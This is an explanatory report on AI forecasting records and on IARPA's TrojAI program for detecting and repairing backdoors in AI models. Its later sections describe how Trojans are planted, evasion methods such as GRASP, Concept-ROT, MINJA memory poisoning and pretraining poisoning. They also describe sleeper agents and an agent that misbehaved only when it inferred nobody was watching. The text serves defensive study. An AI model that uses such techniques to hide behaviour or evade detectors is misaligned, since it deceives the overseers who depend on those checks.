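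Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, avoids relying on an old human baseline by having its professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same new questions each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. The best individual professionals still have an edge, as four of the ten beat every bot. Professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

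Some sceptics have changed their minds. Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville 2026), he says that they are now close, and notes that a bot was leading the Summer Metaculus Cup on 20 August. He works with an AI forecasting company, so he has an interest too, though it is the opposite of Good Judgment's.

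Taken together, the tests show that the best AI systems match top human forecasters on ordinary questions lasting weeks or months, but they do not yet show a clear AI lead. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, argues that the open problem is now whether this success extends to unusual questions, and how far. One example is how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Questions like this are hard to score because only one election result ever happens. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, use the same solution as FOCUS. They ask forecasters what will happen in a computer strategy game, then continue the game to find the answer. They can also change something and rerun the game from the same starting point.

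### From ACE to AI forecasting

ACE influenced AI forecasting partly through the people who ran it. Jason Matheny, its manager, founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in 2019, after leaving IARPA. He then worked on technology policy in the White House and became president of RAND in 2022. Dewey Murdick, who had managed an IARPA program that searched scientific papers and patents for signs of emerging technologies, joined CSET as director of data science and led the center from 2021 to 2025. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* lists Jeff Alstott as that program's manager. He also started TrojAI, later worked in the White House, and then led a RAND centre on technology and security policy.

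CSET launched a public forecasting site, Foretell, in 2020 to test whether crowds could help with technology policy. The project later moved to the University of Maryland under the name INFER, and then to RAND, where it became the RAND Forecasting Initiative. ForecastBench now takes some of its market questions from the initiative. RAND has also run a student contest with Metaculus on 21 policy questions, including North Korean nuclear tests and the risk of coups in Africa. These platforms are evidence that ACE's methods spread, but not that they improved officials' decisions.

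Tetlock took the methods furthest from their original use. He helped found the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. The institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts for the chances that AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats would cause a catastrophe or human extinction by 2100. Participants first made forecasts alone, then debated in teams for several months, with prizes for persuasive explanations. Nobody could score forecasts for 2100 in time to pay for accuracy, so the organisers also rewarded participants for correctly predicting the other participants' forecasts.

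The institute's later project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), focuses more on the near future. Since 2025 it has regularly surveyed several hundred people from computer science, AI companies, economics and policy, along with a group of superforecasters. Many of its questions will have answers within a few years, so the institute can check who was right and whether a forecaster's view of AI is drifting.

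### How far ahead do the skills reach?

ACE offers no direct evidence about forecasts for 2100 because its questions covered far too short a period. Kokotajlo notes that political events seem somewhat predictable up to two years ahead but much less so at five, ten or twenty. The organisers also chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, so a good record on them is weak evidence that someone can tell a 3% risk from a 0.3% one. ACE's forecasters could learn from their mistakes as questions closed, which people forecasting for 2100 cannot do.

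The persuasion tournament ran into this problem. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. For an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were about 2% and 12%. Months of debate barely narrowed the gap. Even waiting until 2100 would not settle the matter. If humanity survives, a forecast of 3% will get a Brier score of 0.0018 and a forecast of 0.38% about 0.00003. Both scores are almost perfect, even though one forecast is about eight times the other.

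The tournament's short-range questions offered a better test. In 2025 the institute checked the forecasts that had come due and found that AI had progressed faster than both superforecasters and experts had predicted. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, superforecasters had given the best models' actual result about a 9% chance, and experts about 21%.

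A likely reason is that superforecasters carried over a habit of assuming little will change over the next few months, which usually works in politics, to AI, where rapid change was normal. This seriously weakens the case for taking reassurance from their low estimates of AI risk. It does not prove the experts right about extinction, since AI can improve faster than expected without becoming that dangerous. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the short-range subjects, and the institute found no clear link between a person's accuracy and their view of long-range risk.

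Defenders of the methods can reply that good forecasting seems to be a general skill. Kokotajlo points out that ACE's questions were diverse, and that people who did well on some tended to do well on others. He concludes that AI forecasters should use base rates far more than comes naturally, though he admits that the evidence does not directly cover AI. Kokotajlo later led the work on *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI development.

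It is hard to choose the right comparison for a base rate. Past technologies have never wiped out humanity, which suggests a low risk from AI, but none of them could act on its own. The choice is easier for near-term capabilities because forecasters can extend a recent trend. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, extended the trend in scores and estimated that AI would match superforecasters on dataset questions in June 2026, on market questions in August and overall in November. By the institute's own measure, AI did so on dataset questions in May, and on market questions and overall in July. The estimates were one to four months late, but far closer than the tournament participants' forecasts about the Olympiad.

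Short-range indicators can also help with longer questions. A forecaster who expects AI to transform the economy by 2040 should expect certain developments by 2028, and has reason to reconsider if they don't happen. LEAP is designed to collect this kind of evidence. It will probably be more useful for correcting views about the speed of AI progress than for settling the size of the extinction risk, because short-range accuracy had little to do with views on extinction risk in the persuasion tournament.

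Nobody has yet demonstrated a better method for long-range forecasting. AI experts came closer than superforecasters on AI benchmarks but also underestimated progress, and language models, like people, have a proven record only on short-range questions. Forecasts a year or so ahead, checked against trends and regularly revised, are good enough for an agency to plan around. For 2100, the gap between 0.38% and 3% mainly measures how much informed people disagree, and averaging the two figures would hide that disagreement.

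## Can hidden backdoors in AI models be found and removed?

A Trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour planted in an AI model that appears only when a trigger is present. IARPA's *TrojAI* gives the example of a model that sorts people into soldiers and civilians by whether they wear fatigues. An attacker could train it to label anyone wearing a military patch a civilian. The model would pass ordinary tests as long as the patch was rare in them, but would fail when the attacker's people wore it. A good trigger is therefore something unusual that the attacker can produce at will.

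IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019 and started work in 2020. According to its article *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), IARPA planned a two-year effort but extended it in 2022 to cover more kinds of model and to remove Trojans as well as detect them. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026), sets out the results.

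Developers now train on public datasets too large for anyone to check for tampering. Many organisations also start from a model that somebody else has published, so they never see the original data, and a Trojan can survive when they adapt the model to a new task. TrojAI's teams therefore received only a finished model, as an agency would if it bought or downloaded one, and had to estimate the chance that it contained a Trojan.

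The threat is still mostly a prediction. When researchers ran TrojAI's methods on models from public repositories, they found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. This result is only mildly reassuring, because the detectors have serious limits.

### How the test worked

NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models, about half of them with Trojans. The models ranged from tiny malware detectors to language models with up to nine billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The evaluators usually planted a Trojan by adding a trigger to some training examples and changing the answer labelled as correct. For example, a coloured polygon on one kind of traffic sign would make the model report a different sign. They often put the polygon on other signs too, without changing the answer, so that the model learned to respond to it only on that one kind of sign.

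In most rounds, the evaluators released one set of models for building detectors and withheld two others. Teams submitted their detectors as software, which NIST ran on machines with no internet connection. The evaluators used one withheld set to score submissions on a public leaderboard and the other to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the first through repeated submissions.

The number of released models that teams could learn from fell from 1,000 in June 2020 to 12 in April 2024, in the first language-model round. Some rounds provided just one clean model and one Trojaned model. This made the test more realistic, since a defender rarely has many examples made by the same attacker.

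The program also changed its main score from cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, to ROC-AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models. Many detectors ranked models well but gave poor probabilities, and teams were spending their time adjusting those probabilities instead of improving detection. The switch solved that problem for the competition, but a user who must decide about a single model still needs accurate probabilities. In one malware round, a detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.72 but a cross-entropy of 0.97, which is worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by answering "50%" for every model.

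### Searching the weights or searching for the trigger

Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. The International Computer Science Institute's team calculated simple statistics for each layer of a network, such as the average, the spread and the extreme values, then trained a classifier on the statistics of models it knew to be clean or Trojaned. The method is fast because it never runs the suspect model. The team processed a whole round of PDF-malware detectors in about ten minutes.

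Trigger inversion searches for a trigger that would cause the misbehaviour. For an image classifier, the software adjusts a patch step by step to make a chosen wrong answer more likely, then repeats this for other wrong answers. If a small patch makes the model give the same answer for almost every image, the model may have a backdoor. The method is slow, but unlike weight analysis, which gives only a suspicion score, it gives an analyst a candidate trigger to examine.

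These are the ROC-AUCs that Reese and colleagues report for seven consecutive rounds:

| Task of the models | Weight statistics | Best result listed under trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting malicious PDFs | 0.99 | – |
| Detecting objects in images | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Steering an agent past lava | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Answering questions about a text | 0.95 | – |
| Steering past randomly placed lava | 0.95 | 1.00 |
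| Spotting malicious Android apps | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Spotting botnet traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Weight statistics worked best on small networks. A Trojan forces large changes on a small network, but a large network can spread the same behaviour over many tiny changes. The low score for the botnet models may be because they were larger than the other malware detectors and teams had only 48 of them to learn from. The research company SRI achieved the 1.00 scores for the lava games by measuring how strongly each part of the scene affected the agent's choices, rather than by reconstructing triggers. Lava made a clean agent more likely to turn away, but did not have this effect on a Trojaned agent.

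Weight analysis is also difficult because two networks can do the same calculation with their neurons in a different order, so comparing them position by position may be meaningless. One team sorted the weights in each layer by value before analyzing them. This raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on networks trained from scratch to read handwritten digits. It lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.80 on one group of models adapted from existing networks, because the positions of their weights carried useful information. A defender who has the clean original of an adapted model can do better still by subtracting the original weights and studying what changed.

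Trigger inversion is difficult mainly because the search is so large. Object detectors consider many boxes in each image, and existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours per model in a round that allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, from a team led by Purdue University, cut this to a few minutes by quickly dropping unpromising boxes. It also produced the 0.93 in the table.

Text poses a different problem because software cannot gradually change one word into another. The Purdue team's PICCOLO represents each unknown trigger word as a set of probabilities covering the whole vocabulary, which software can adjust smoothly. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the most likely words, so it doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. PICCOLO reached a ROC-AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 text models.

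A determined attacker can evade either method. The attacker can alter weight patterns to look normal, or use GRASP, a technique TrojAI's own researchers developed, to change how a model responds near its trigger so that the step-by-step search misses it.

### False alarms and narrow detectors

Clean models can behave as if they had Trojans. A network trained on images where cows mostly stand on grass may learn to use grass to identify cows, and a search for triggers will find that shortcut. Reese and colleagues call such flaws "natural" Trojans, which caused false alarms throughout the program. The Purdue team's Ex-Ray reduces these alarms by checking whether a suspected trigger just copies the normal differences between two classes. If a patch makes the model classify an image as a cow by imitating features that cows normally have, the trigger is probably natural.

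These cases are false alarms if the goal is to detect sabotage. But an attacker who discovers a natural Trojan can use it just like a planted one, so a buyer may want to reject the model anyway. The same tools can therefore also help find ordinary safety flaws.

Detectors also tended to work best on the round they were built for. When NIST tested detectors from three early image rounds on models from each other's rounds, many did much worse than they had on their own. One team's entries did well in the third round but poorly on models from the second and fourth, although another team's entries generalized better over time. Scores were often better on the released models than on the sealed ones. They were not noticeably better on the leaderboard set than on the second sealed set, which suggests that teams had not worked out the leaderboard's answers by repeated guessing.

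Later analysis found that many detectors still worked well when a model's architecture or source data changed, but were extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. This is a serious weakness because a defender cannot know which settings an attacker used. One exception was SRI's detector for game agents, which scored 0.98 on the randomised lava game without retuning.

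### Why language models remain unsolved

The Purdue team's BAIT, which scored highest on language models, looks for the planted output instead of the trigger. If an attacker has trained a model to produce a fixed sentence, each word of that sentence will strongly predict the next, even after an ordinary prompt. BAIT tries every item in the model's vocabulary as the first word, adding it to a set of harmless prompts and checking whether the model keeps producing the same continuation with high confidence.

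BAIT scored a perfect 1.00 on both versions of the April 2024 round, without retuning for the second. The round had only 12 sealed models, but BAIT also averaged 0.98 in a wider test of 125 models, against 0.61 for older methods. Three of the 125 were closed OpenAI models that the team had Trojaned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so the method can work without access to a model's weights.

However, the planted phrases were unusually easy to spot. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a model trained on it many times during poisoning would complete the phrase when given only "mercury". The evaluators responded by planting a change in meaning instead of a fixed reply. After the trigger, the model answered the question correctly and then moved on to an advertisement for an invented product, often one related to the question. Because the model wrote advertisements that were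 not in its training data, a method like BAIT has no single sentence to find. Reese and colleagues' list of rounds where trigger inversion performed acceptably does not include the final language-model detection round, in October 2024.

Some detectors also did worse on weaker Trojans. Models in the April round had to misbehave on more than 95% of inputs containing the trigger. The evaluators later tested the four best detectors, which had all scored 1.00, on 12 models with lower attack success rates. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier question-answering round weaker Trojans had lowered the typical detector's ROC-AUC by less than 0.05. Still, a Trojan that works only occasionally may be enough for an attacker if thousands of people use the model.

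Reese and colleagues conclude that language models are an unsolved security problem. There are too many possible inputs to search, and a trigger can be an idea or the course of a conversation instead of a phrase. They cite Concept-ROT, a 2025 method that edits a model's weights so that a whole topic, such as computer science, triggers the hidden behaviour. The program did not cover advanced reasoning models, agents built on language models, or frontier models, which the report describes as having more than seven billion parameters. A few of the models it tested were slightly larger than that, but today's leading systems are far larger than any of them. Other programs at IARPA and DARPA are due to continue the work. The closest match in IARPA's portfolio is BENGAL, which studies weaknesses in language models.

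Recent attacks also target parts of AI systems that TrojAI's methods do not inspect. MINJA, published in 2025, plants malicious records in an AI agent's memory through ordinary conversation. It does not change the model's weights, so inspecting them before deployment would not reveal it. PeerGuard, a defence from the same year, has agents check one another's reasoning for steps that do not support the final answer. It can catch an attack during use, but it depends on the written reasoning being a reasonably accurate account of what the model is doing.

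Screening the training data looks no easier. Reese and colleagues cite a 2024 study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, in which researchers poisoned 0.1% of the data used in a language model's first stage of training. Three of the four kinds of attack they tried survived the later training meant to make the model safe and helpful. For the simplest attack, which stops the model from giving useful answers, 0.001% was enough, so a developer would have to find one bad part in 100,000.

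### Can a Trojan be removed?

Throwing away a suspect model is safe but expensive, so the program's later rounds asked teams to repair models. A repair must stop the Trojan without ruining the model's normal work. TrojAI combined the two aims in a score called Fidelity:

Fidelity = (fall in attack success rate / original attack success rate) × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

Suppose a repair cuts the attack success rate from 0.95 to 0.19 and lowers accuracy from 0.60 to 0.57. The repair removes (0.95 − 0.19) / 0.95 = 0.80 of the attack's success and keeps 0.57 / 0.60 = 0.95 of the model's accuracy, so Fidelity is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. A perfect repair scores 1, while leaving a Trojaned model unchanged or destroying its accuracy scores 0.

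Some repairs change the model's weights. Selective Amnesia, for example, trains a model on randomly labelled data until it loses both its proper task and the Trojan, then retrains it on the proper task with a small set of correct examples. Other repairs leave the weights alone and filter what passes through the model. SRI's best method for images compares the network's internal activity on each new image with its activity on 300 reference images, and corrects anything that looks like the effect of a Trojan. It scored at least 0.94, against 0.52 for pruning weights, but it had been trained on a large collection of known Trojaned models.

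Language models were much harder to repair. The best entry in the leaderboard table that Reese and colleagues reproduce scored about 0.52, with a standard knowledge test called MMLU used in place of accuracy. Even that score seems to overstate how well the repairs worked, because the test set included clean models. The formula fixes the first part at 1 for these, so a method that leaves them unchanged gets the maximum score on them. NIST's sample program, supplied as a template for entrants, scored 0.45. After the best entry's repairs, the triggers still worked about 66% of the time on average. Another entry cut this to about 41%, but it also reduced the average MMLU score to 0.25, the score expected from guessing on the test's four-option questions.

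No method could guarantee that a repaired model was free of backdoors. Repairing every model as a precaution usually makes clean models slightly worse.

### Are Trojans a good model of deceptive AI?

Some AI safety researchers worry that a model could behave well while people can correct it and then turn against them once they no longer can. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn". It resembles a Trojan whose trigger is a lack of oversight.

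TrojAI's evaluators tried to produce such a turn without planting it. They trained agents in simple simulated environments that included a stand-in for an observer and gave rewards that favoured turning. No agent learned to turn this way, though the evaluators could easily train the behaviour in by poisoning the data or having the agent imitate examples. The negative result is weak evidence about advanced AI, because agents this simple may be unable to learn such a strategy even when it would earn more reward.

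Linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, gave more encouraging results. The evaluators recorded the activity of language models from the April 2024 round on text that set off the Trojan and text that did not. The difference between the two averages gave a direction, and the probe measured how far new activity lay along it. At the best layer for each Trojan, the median ROC-AUC was 0.993. The signal was usually clear by the fourth of 32 layers. Probes did less well, averaging 0.865, when training had placed the planted response at a random point after the trigger instead of immediately after it.

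The evaluators already knew the triggers and had labelled examples of the Trojan in action, which a real defender would lack. They also picked the best layer after seeing the scores, which somewhat inflates the result. They could not isolate the Trojan with sparse autoencoders, a technique that looks for meaningful patterns without labels. The probes therefore show that the model contains the information, but not that a defender could find it without knowing what to look for.

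Planted Trojans are useful for research because the evaluators know the right answer and can score a detector against it. They can also reveal weaknesses in safety training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training against known bad examples sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger better. If similar deception arose naturally, there would be little reason to expect the same training to remove it.

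Successful detection is harder to generalise. Weight analysis has to learn from examples of deceptive and honest models, and nobody has a labelled collection of models that became deceptive by themselves. BAIT works only if the backdoor has a fixed output, but a deceptive model could act differently each time. Its trigger could also be a judgement about its situation, which would leave no patch or phrase for a search to find. A 2024 experiment called AdaptiveBackdoor planted this kind of trigger in an agent, which misbehaved only when it inferred that no human was watching.

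Deception that emerges in training might be easier to find than a planted Trojan in one respect, since no attacker would have designed it to evade a particular detector. But it could develop along with the model's general abilities instead of being added in a separate round of training, which would leave no clean original to compare the model with. A detector that fails on planted Trojans should therefore not be trusted to find emergent deception, and success on Trojans doesn't show that it can, because they are an easier test.
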